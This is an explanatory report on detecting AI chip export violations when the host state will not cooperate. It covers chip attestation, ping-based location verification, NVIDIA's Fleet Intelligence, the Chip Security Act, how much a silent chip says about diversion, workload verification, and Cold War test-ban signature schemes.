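# Detecting AI chip violations that the host country will not let anyone stop

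## What does it mean to detect a violation that no one can stop?

An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor that companies use to train or run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, chiefly to keep them from China and its armed forces, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Legislators and chip companies have therefore begun to treat the chips as a source of evidence. A chip can hold a signing key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. With this key it can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and condition that someone in another country can check. With additional technology, it can also provide evidence of its location.

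Suppose the US Commerce Department licenses the sale of a thousand AI chips to a cloud company in one country. Eight months later, a server in a neighbouring country sends a signal to one of those chips, and the signed reply comes back too quickly for the chip to be in the licensed country. The Department asks the neighbouring government to let inspectors in. The government refuses, calls the matter internal, and declines to seize or return the chips, which keep running.

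Three parties are involved. The rule-setter is the state or treaty body whose rule applies to the chips, here the United States. The host state is the country where the chips are located. The operator is the company or agency that runs them, and it may or may not share the host state's aims.

### Four steps

The word "caught" would cover four different achievements in this case, and the United States could manage some of them without the others.

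Detection means that the rule-setter has good reason to believe someone has broken the rule. The timed reply provides that reason, at least for the chip that replied, but it is much weaker evidence about the other 999 chips.

Attribution means establishing which person, firm or government is responsible. The reply identifies the chip and gives its maximum distance from the server, but it doesn't identify who is responsible. The licensed buyer may have resold the chips, a broker may have lied to the buyer, or a thief may have stolen them from a warehouse. The host government may have arranged the violation or may have learned of it from the American request.

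Proving a violation means convincing someone other than whoever set the rule. American officials may trust the server and the company that issued the signing keys, but a third government needs a reason to trust either, particularly if the accused government says the Americans made the evidence up.

A remedy ends a violation or penalizes someone for it. Inspection, seizure and shutdown are local remedies, since they need access to the chips or the host's consent. Other states can also respond from outside, without asking the host, by imposing sanctions or refusing to sell more chips. When a violation is described as one "that no one can stop", the local remedies are unavailable, but the outside responses may still be available. Most of the disagreement about chip evidence is about how useful those outside responses are.

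The steps also need not come in order. A government can cut off a suspect buyer on a hunch, without proof that would satisfy anyone else, and it can identify a culprit from secret intelligence it will never publish. It can also reach a remedy against a person while the chips stay where they are. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). An indictment can bring a defendant to court, but it does not stop a processor that is already running in somebody else's data centre.

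### Three kinds of host

How much evidence arrives, and for how long, depends a good deal on why the host is uncooperative.

An operator that breaks the rules may keep answering the rule-setter's queries even while the host state shields it. The operator may want software updates, repairs or next year's chips, and may have no quarrel with the rule-setter. Or the reports may be sent automatically, and nobody has turned them off. Detection then works about as well as it ever will, but the rule-setter cannot get into the site to stop the violation.

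Another government may simply ignore the violation. Its customs officers do not open the crates, and its ministries do not answer letters. The operator in this case is more likely to be a smuggler's customer with strong reasons to hide, so the rule-setter may get only silence, meaning that a chip does not send a report when it is due, for whatever reason. A dead power supply produces the same silence as a deliberate disconnection. This host is probably the most open to persuasion, though, because it has little of its own at stake in the chips.

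The hardest case is when the host state is itself the violator. Its army or a ministry runs the chips, or tells a company how to run them. The state controls the building, the network and the staff, so it can stop the reports, try to falsify them, or dispute the ones that have already got out. This is the case where the rule-setter would most like good evidence and is least likely to have it.

A host can also move from one of these positions to another, possibly in response to an accusation. A government that had ignored a smuggler might start protecting him once a foreign power publicly accuses the country.

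### Which rules are at issue

The rule in the opening example is an export licence, which ties a chip to a buyer and a place, so evidence of the chip's location is well suited to detecting a violation.

Limits on who may use a chip are different, since a user can break them without moving the chip. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Chinese AI firms' remote use of advanced chips in data centres outside China as a workaround that Congress now wants to close; the Commerce Department already has new rules on remote access. An accurate location report from such a chip would not reveal the breach, which depends on who the customer is. The operator's account records may show that.

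Some proposed treaties would also bar states from training AI models beyond some threshold, though none is in force. A breach would depend on what the chips compute, so a verifier would need evidence about the workload, and the violator might well be a government. Location records would still help somewhat, because a verifier has to know roughly how many chips a country has before investigating what those chips are doing. Rehman (2026) makes this argument in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* for keeping a compulsory register of exported chips now.

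### Watching without stopping: Fleet Intelligence

Existing systems are designed to detect violations without providing a remedy, so the lack of one does not mean they have failed.

The largest example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing capacity on AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025 and said that, by the time of the announcement, it covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip NVIDIA sells). Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. NVIDIA also said that it would keep checking customers' sites after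 shipment. The announcement came as Congress was about to question the company's chief executive over reports that its best chips had reached China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's judgement that the announcement marked a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

The software began as a maintenance product. NVIDIA first described it, before it had its present name, as a way to monitor power use and overheating and get early warning of failing parts. The customer installs a small program on its own machines, and the program streams data about each GPU to an online portal that NVIDIA hosts. The software can take an inventory of GPUs but cannot change their configuration or interfere with their operation. NVIDIA added that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware and no kill switch (a way to disable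 them remotely).

So if a GPU with this software turned up in the wrong country, an auditor might learn of it, but the GPU would keep working as before. The design also depends heavily on the operator. NVIDIA originally offered the service as opt-in and described the data as "customer-managed". The November requirement changes which customers must run the program, but NVIDIA did not announce any new capabilities for it. If a neocloud removed the program, NVIDIA would have to respond from outside it, most obviously by refusing to sell to that neocloud, and this works only on a firm that wants more chips.

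Coverage is a further limit. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defence of the bill of that name, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone. NVIDIA's tool covered fewer chips than that in total two years later, and people who buy smuggled chips are unlikely to install it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make this kind of monitoring a legal duty. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. Its central provision would have the Commerce Department require every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally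 to a "destination of concern". Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

The word "mechanism" is broader than it sounds. The fullest public version is the text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June, and it lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
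- periodic certification, by a US-headquartered company or another body that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing a signal to it and back from a server at a known place;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An uncooperative host hinders some of these methods much more than others. Auditors need permission to enter the country and the site. Certification needs a trustworthy company that still controls the chips, and after a diversion there may be no such company. Only the timed signal can work from outside the country, and only while the chip stays connected. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits are not necessarily random or at short notice, so an operator could move the incriminating chips before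 the auditors came.

The bill's reporting duty for companies has changed since 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critique of the 2025 version, describes a requirement that companies notify BIS when they obtain "credible information" of diversion or tampering. Rehman quotes the committee's March 2026 text, which has a different trigger for reporting.

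| Version | Deadline for the first mechanisms | What companies would report to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | Credible information that a chip is in an unauthorised place or that someone has tampered with it |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | Any case where a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after reasonable time for checks and repairs |
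| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | One year | The same, but Commerce may leave the duty out of its rule |

The new trigger matters when the host country is uncooperative. Under the 2025 wording, a company whose chip had stopped responding could argue that it had no information, credible or not. Under the March wording, the lack of a response counts as a failure to confirm, and the company has to report it. Huizenga's June text partly weakens this because it says only that the rule "may include" a reporting requirement, which allows the rule to omit one.

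The 2025 version left room for a remedy inside the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law describes it as directing Commerce to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms to check their workload or modify their functionality, by degrading performance or through a kill switch. A clause in Huizenga's June text bars reading it as an instruction to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area). The committee's text of March 2026 seems to have contained a similar bar. *Action Alert* (2026), which the pro-bill advocacy group FDD Action issued the day before the vote, lists a rule of construction that keeps required mechanisms from affecting functionality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which quotes the bill's clause about kill switches and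 geofencing, acknowledges that a chip with location verification would go on processing AI workloads exactly as designed after someone had moved it.

The same group overstates the Act's effect when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to Commerce to require them. It does not stop a company from building one, and a neighbouring clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged.

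The enforcement provisions in the June text also apply to companies and people whom American law can reach. They would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Violations would count as violations of existing export law. The text contains very little about governments that refuse to cooperate. The closest provision directs Commerce to work out how the rules apply in countries whose data-localisation or privacy laws get in the way, and to be flexible there. A host state could read this as a sign that passing such laws would earn it more lenient treatment.

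The Chip Security Act now depends on the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), an item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July 2026 that Senate leaders would include the Act in their version, along with two other bills on chip exports to China. Beijing objected within days (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the addition of all three measures. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. As of 4 December they had not released the final text, so it was unclear whether reporting would be compulsory. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measures, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country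 it goes to". That fairly describes what the Chip Security Act would achieve if it works, which is detection only.

People who think detection is worthwhile even when no one can stop the violation argue that other states can act on the evidence without the host's permission, by withholding further chips or imposing sanctions, and that some operators will not cheat if they expect to be exposed. Sceptics answer that the chips still keep running, and that a violation everyone can see but nobody punishes may weaken the rule more than a hidden one would.

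## What evidence can a chip give when its host is uncooperative?

AI chips on sale today can prove their identity and, with extra software and a network of servers, their approximate location. They can prove very little about what they are computing. All of this evidence has to leave the building over a network the operator controls, so the rule-setter receives it only as long as the operator lets it through.

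### How a chip proves its identity

Chip makers developed attestation for cloud computing. A customer who rents a chip in someone else's data centre wants to know, before sending it confidential data, that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it). NVIDIA's H100 provides this assurance in five steps, most of which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of that chip, sets out in detail:

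1. At manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for it, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
2. Each time the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, and it uses the first key to certify the second. The second key signs the reports.
3. The verifier, meaning whoever is checking, sends a fresh random number called a nonce, and the chip includes the nonce in its report.
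4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's own root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and then its 64 records. Each record holds a hash, a short number computed from a piece of firmware or a setting, which comes out differently if anyone has changed the original. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.

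In the third step, which *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same generation of chips, the verifier rejects any report that lacks the nonce it has just sent. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains that this stops anyone from presenting an old report as a new one. This matters a good deal in export enforcement because, without the nonce, an operator could save a report from when the chip was in its licensed building and send it again after moving the chip.

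A valid report shows that a particular genuine chip was running approved firmware after the verifier sent its challenge. It does not show who owns the chip or where it is. The report also depends on NVIDIA at every stage. Even Intel, which runs its own checking service, gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A government that distrusts American companies may object to that.

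The first NVIDIA generation with this feature was Hopper, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* cover Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, for both single-chip and multi-chip machines. NVIDIA's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, supports both generations and the newer Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On those chips, the tool collects signed measurements daily or on demand, and an NVIDIA server returns a pass or a fail. An H100 can also sign a report, but Fleet Intelligence does not use this, so for H100s an auditor would have only the inventory and health data that the tool sends.

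A rougher way to recognise a chip, which doesn't need NVIDIA's keys, is to measure the tiny delays between its processing units and its memory. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that the pattern of these delays stayed almost constant through six hours at full load and told two Blackwell chips apart every time. But the two chips were different models, and chips of the same model are harder to tell apart. The method also requires someone to run a test program on the chip, so it needs more cooperation from the operator than attestation does.

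### What a timed reply proves

Ping-based location verification adds a clock to this exchange: the server that sends the challenge also times the signed reply. The first full proposal for AI chips came in 2024 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the arithmetic. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so only half of the time counts towards the distance:

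greatest distance = ½ × t × 200 km = 100t km, where t is the round trip in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of that server. This rules out China, because even Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, since Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond is the speed of light in ordinary fibre. To set a limit that holds for any kind of link, a verifier has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the 6-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 900 km. When IAPS applied this stricter figure to real ping times, it found that chips close to a server would often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to prove that they were close.

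Real signals are slow because they rarely take the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travelled about 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the two cities are only some 7,500 km apart. The time the chip takes to prepare its signature also counts as distance, so each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius.

Congestion, a detour or a deliberate pause can delay a chip's reply to a server, but nothing can make the reply arrive before light could have covered the distance. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, provided that the signing key has stayed inside the chip and the server is where the verifier thinks it is. A slow reply proves almost nothing, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a bad connection.

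A chip's reply time can show that it isn't where its licence requires without showing which country it is in. Suppose a chip is licensed for Singapore, and a server in Tokyo gets a reply from it in 20 milliseconds. The chip is therefore within 2,000 km of Tokyo. Singapore is over 5,000 km away, so the United States has evidence of a breach. But the area within 2,000 km of Tokyo includes Japan and South Korea as well as Shanghai, so the United States can't yet say that the chip is in China.

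Proving that a chip is in China requires a circle that fits inside China's borders, but a circle drawn around a server in another country always includes part of that country. Servers in several neighbouring countries can sometimes provide the proof together, if their circles overlap only on Chinese soil. However, every reply has to be fast, and the operator can delay any of them. One quick reply to a server close to the forbidden site would be enough, but that server would stand on territory the host state controls. Some borders also have sites on either side that are too close together to tell apart by reply time. IAPS points out that Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a difference of one millisecond.

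Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* is more hopeful about slow replies, which enlarge the area where the chip might be. It argues that an area that is too large, or that includes an adversary's territory, is itself suspicious and should lead a company to alert the authorities. That seems a good reason to investigate but weak grounds for an accusation, since a congested cable enlarges the area in the same way.

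The size of the circle depends mostly on the distance to the closest server. Alpay and Alpay tested this with public measurement servers on rented GPUs that nobody was trying to hide. For a machine in Sofia, they reached 30 servers, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test correctly rejected nine of 11 decoy cities but accepted Reykjavik as readily as Sofia. For a B200, a Blackwell chip, they had 168 usable measurement points, placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 decoys. The nearest point had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which means it was at most 79 km from the chip. They placed an older V100, in a region with fewer servers, within 270 km. They also had to discard one probe whose reading was physically impossible, apparently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place, so a rule-setter that relies on public servers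 has to check the servers too.

The system would be cheap by industry standards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, nonetheless called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could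 track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions. The H100 prototype makes Foster's account easy to believe, though a service that covers hundreds of thousands of chips would take more work.

Even a finished system would have two gaps. A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power and can't reply, so a diversion in transit would go undetected while it was happening, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The second gap is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, an objection raised in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*.

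### Violations, inconsistencies and silence

A rule-setter that queries its exported chips will find most of them where they should be. The rest fall into three groups, which deserve very different degrees of confidence.

The strongest evidence a chip can provide is a positive report of a violation, which is a validly signed reply that came back too fast for the chip to be at its licensed site. Such a reply has few innocent explanations. One is that the rule-setter's records may be out of date, for instance because the operator moved the chip with permission and a clerk failed to record it.

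An inconsistent report is one that arrives but does not match the record. The reply may take 40 milliseconds where it used to take five, or the firmware hashes may differ from NVIDIA's reference values. Such a report warrants questions, but the explanation is often innocent. NVIDIA warned customers about one such case. Some Hopper chips have a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, which alters the measurements that attestation checks. Older driver software did not recognise the change as legitimate, so healthy chips that NVIDIA had repaired failed attestation. IAPS acknowledges that ping times can also jump when a data centre changes its internet connection.

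The chip may also send no report at all, and a determined host will usually choose this outcome. An honest reply from a chip in the wrong place would incriminate the operator, and forging a reply takes skill and may go wrong in a way that the verifier notices. Disconnecting the chip is easier and leaves no reply to examine. Alpay and Alpay concede that a host with physical control can block their own method by cutting the power, declining to run the test, or keeping the machine away from any service that could reach it.

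Three proposals for location verification are designed to let honest owners demonstrate compliance, but a dishonest owner can decline to take part. IAPS describes a way for owners to make claims about their chips that others can verify, and says explicitly that it would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS ask exporters or end users to start the ping themselves.

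How soon a chip stops reporting depends on what its operator fears. IAPS borrows a classification that divides adversaries into three groups. The first would spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. The second would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, such as a shell company with ties to a hostile government. The third, mainly hostile states and their intelligence agencies, would spend a great deal and do not care who finds out. A shell company has some reason to keep its chips reporting, because IAPS lists chips that stop reporting among the things regulators should investigate, but a state that runs the chips itself has hardly any reason to do so.

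An operator may also have practical reasons to keep reporting. Fleet Intelligence is free, and its early warnings of faults are valuable to anyone with thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA could go further and make software updates or warranty repairs depend on regular reports. Access to next year's chips is probably an even stronger incentive. These incentives have little effect on a smuggler's customer, who is unlikely to have a valid warranty and would not have bought from NVIDIA directly anyway. They also fail with a government that expects to lose its supply whatever it does. Positive reports will therefore come disproportionately from operators who are careless, who don't know that their chips were smuggled, or who still want something from the manufacturer.

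### How suspicious is a silent chip?

Chips can be silent for innocent reasons, and the more common those reasons are, the weaker silence is as evidence of diversion. Suppose a country has 10,000 licensed chips, smugglers have diverted 200 of them (2%), and 180 of the diverted chips (90%) are silent. Some of the 9,800 lawful chips are silent too. The chance that a silent chip has been diverted is 180 divided by the total number of silent chips.

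| Share of lawful chips that are silent | Silent lawful chips | Silent diverted chips | Chance that a silent chip is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 180 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 180 | 79% |

The smugglers behave identically in both rows, and only the share of lawful chips that go silent differs. When that share is 5%, an investigator who follows up on a silent chip will find an innocent explanation almost three times out of four. When it is 0.5%, the chip will turn out to be smuggled about four times out of five.

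These numbers are invented, and the real rate of innocent silence is unknown because no such system has run at scale. Avellar and Grunewald cite an operational study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of hardware and memory failures. If nobody told the rule-setter about replacements, dead chips alone would bring the silent share close to 0.5% within a year, before counting chips in storage, in transit or behind a misconfigured firewall. The better row of the table is therefore achievable only if operators report retirements and planned outages. A rule-setter could get that information from lawful operators without help from the smugglers or the government that protects them.

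The result also depends on how common smuggling is, which nobody knows well. If 5% of innocent chips still go silent but smugglers divert 10% of all chips instead of 2%, the probability that a silent chip has been diverted is 67%. If they divert only 0.2%, the probability is between 3% and 4%. Two officials can therefore calculate correctly and still draw very different conclusions from the same silence if one believes smuggling is much more common than the other does.

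The evidence is much better at showing that a chip is lawful than at showing that it has been diverted. In the first row, 9,310 lawful chips and 20 diverted ones are still answering, so a chip that answers has only about a 0.2% chance of having been diverted, even before anyone checks the timing of its reply.

A thousand silent chips in one hall may provide little more evidence of diversion than one, because chips in the same building share a power supply and an internet connection and so fall silent together. For example, two chips from the same shipment might be either both diverted or both lawful, with the rates in the first row. If their silences were independent, the second silent chip would raise the probability of diversion from 27% to 87%. But if a lawful pair only ever falls silent through a shared power cut, and a diverted pair only because someone unplugs both, the second silent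 chip adds no evidence and the probability stays at 27%.

Other details help more than the count. A power cut would not last eight months, so a silence that long needs a different explanation. If the data centre's public website still works, the building has power and a connection. If one buyer's chips stop responding in three cities in the same week while other buyers' chips nearby keep responding, a local fault is an unlikely cause.

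A host state can remove most of this information by ordering every operator in the country to stop reporting. Neither lawful nor diverted chips would then report, so the chance that any one of them is diverted would return to the original 2%. The rule-setter would learn something about the government from the order, but almost nothing about which chips to look for.

### Comparing the methods

In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the most systematic comparison so far of ways to locate exported chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the study to Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The study assesses whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Geolocation covers satellite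 positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification.

Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

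Feldgoise writes that ping-based verification has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness" and that inspections remain valuable for the enforcement work that follows a lead. Location checks produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. The added expense may deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise considers the amount unknowable. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain, because estimates have to start from schemes already uncovered. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

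The finding is less reassuring when the host is uncooperative, because the state can keep inspectors out and the operator can disconnect the chips. The simulation ranks methods by diverted chips found per dollar, but an inspector who finds a chip can also see whose building it is in and who is running it. If the government denies the violation, that evidence may matter more than a low cost per chip. Inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers deceived inspectors on site.

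Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which might suit a difficult host because no inspector has to enter a data centre. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, while CSET finds mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. They may differ partly because Avellar and Grunewald attach conditions, including secure storage and embassy staff who can recognise a substitute chip. An operator who wants more chips might comply even while its government turns inspectors away, unless the government also stops the parcel. A state-run data centre would not answer the request, and BIS would have to interpret the lack of a response.

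### Evidence about the workload

Methods for verifying what a chip computes are years behind methods for verifying where it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Software-based location checks are "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations still needs research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Current GPUs have performance counters designed for debugging, but Ansari considers these the weakest basis for a meter that has to withstand an adversary.

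In proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, along with a record of the data. A verifier later repeats some of the training steps to check whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. Researchers have not yet produced a version that is both secure and efficient, and the method also depends on the developer handing over the records.

The best workload evidence today comes from outside the chip. Classifiers can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Accuracy falls when a developer splits training among several providers. The measurements also belong to the data centre, so a hostile host can withhold them.

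Attestation has become more applicable to this problem in the past year. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that its main limitation was that secure computing on GPUs did not yet extend to several chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes Blackwell systems that encrypt the links between GPUs and let a remote party verify the whole setup. The signed evidence includes a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which would let a verifier confirm that a particular approved program had started.

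Verifying a treaty on large training runs would need more evidence than that. The measurement at launch identifies the training program but doesn't record how much computing it goes on to do, and the same program can produce a small model in an afternoon or, with enough chips and time, a model that the treaty forbids. Confidential computing is also designed to hide the data and the model from outsiders, including a verifier. Training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips, so a verifier would need evidence from all of them.

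New hardware could close some of this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. It estimates that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Technicians would have to open the servers to install it, which an uncooperative host would not allow, so chips already in such a country would not get the processor.

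Avellar and Grunewald list ten methods that governments or companies could put in place within about a year, but only two concern how chips are used. Exporters could compare a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, and auditors could examine how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the first method as low and the second as medium. Neither involves a signed report from a chip. If the host refuses the auditors as well, a rule-setter can still use infrared images taken from above to detect an undeclared data centre by its heat, but power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

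## Can the evidence convince a government that trusts neither side?

A signed report can convince the United States but leave other governments unsure. Suppose American officials ask Brazil to join sanctions over the thousand chips in the opening example, and offer the timed reply as proof. The accused government says the Americans faked it. Brazil can check the signature and find it valid, but that proves only that whoever produced the reply had the chip's signing key.

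An American company certifies the chips and, in a system such as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, also judges their reports. The accused government could therefore allege several kinds of forgery:

- The company kept a copy of the key and signed a reply that the chip never sent.
- The company issued a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.
- The company's checking service gave a false result.
- The American server recorded a false time.

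Even if these possibilities are all unlikely, Brazil can't rule them out when all the evidence comes from one side, and that is enough to leave it unconvinced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips.

Someone other than the Americans could also forge the evidence. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from some commercial hardware, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not conclusive. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. A smuggler could make a diverted chip look as if it had never moved, and an accused government could claim it had been framed.

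### The test-ban stations

Arms controllers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations for boreholes on Soviet soil. The stations would show the United States whether the Soviet Union was keeping to a proposed ban on all nuclear tests.

*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), by Gustavus Simmons, describes how he and others at Sandia worked towards a solution. The Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything the station sent, because the Americans could otherwise have used the station to send out intelligence. The United States, as monitor, had to know that the Soviets hadn't altered the readings or substituted their own. Encrypting the readings would have protected them from tampering but also hidden them from the host.

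In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise using one secret key. The station would send its readings unencrypted and add a short code, computed from the readings with the key. Without the key, the Soviets couldn't produce a valid code for false readings. After each transmission the Americans would give them the key, so they could recompute the code and confirm it hid no message. By changing keys for every block of data, the station could cut the Soviets' wait to about the time of a two-way satellite relay. The Soviets still had to trust the Americans during that wait. And because both sides ended up with the same key, either could have written the record, so it proved nothing to anyone else.

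Digital signatures removed the wait. A secret key signs each message, and a public key checks the signature without revealing the secret key. The station would hold the secret key and erase it if anyone tampered with the equipment. The Soviets would have the public key and could check each message, even before letting it leave the country. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes a version in which the station sends its signed data to both countries and perhaps to the United Nations, and similar Soviet stations might operate in the United States.

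This satisfied the host and the monitor but not an outsider. The Americans knew the secret key, so they could sign an invented record of an explosion. Simmons notes that the risk of forgery would not matter if the United States meant to respond alone, as it did in 1962, when it resumed atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union broke a joint moratorium. But if it needed to persuade the United Nations or NATO, the Soviets could call any incriminating record a forgery, and the Americans couldn't prove otherwise.

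Sandia then considered making a key from three random numbers, one each from the monitor, the host and a third party. The station would combine them with an operation called "exclusive or", which gives 1 in each position where an odd number of the binary digits are 1. For example, 1010, 0110 and 0011 combine to make 1111. Someone who knew only two of the numbers would learn nothing about the key. The logic was sound, but all three parties would have had to trust the equipment that held the combined key.

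In the final design, each party would build its own signing device and load it with a secret key that only that party knew. Every record would pass through all three devices, and everyone would have all three public keys. To forge a record, someone would need all three secret keys, each held by a different party.

The third device stops the host from disowning a record. If there were only two devices, the host could publish its own secret key and claim that the monitor, which now had both keys, had forged the evidence. With three, the monitor would still lack the third party's key. If the host and the third party conspired, the monitor could still recognise genuine records by its own signature, though it might be unable to convince anyone else.

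Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* presents its signature scheme as a complete technical solution, reached after nearly two decades of work. Each participant has to trust only the part it supplied, and any forgery can be detected unless all the participants collude. However, the paper assumes a working station and a cheater who manipulates its data, and the signatures would not stop a host from cutting the cable.

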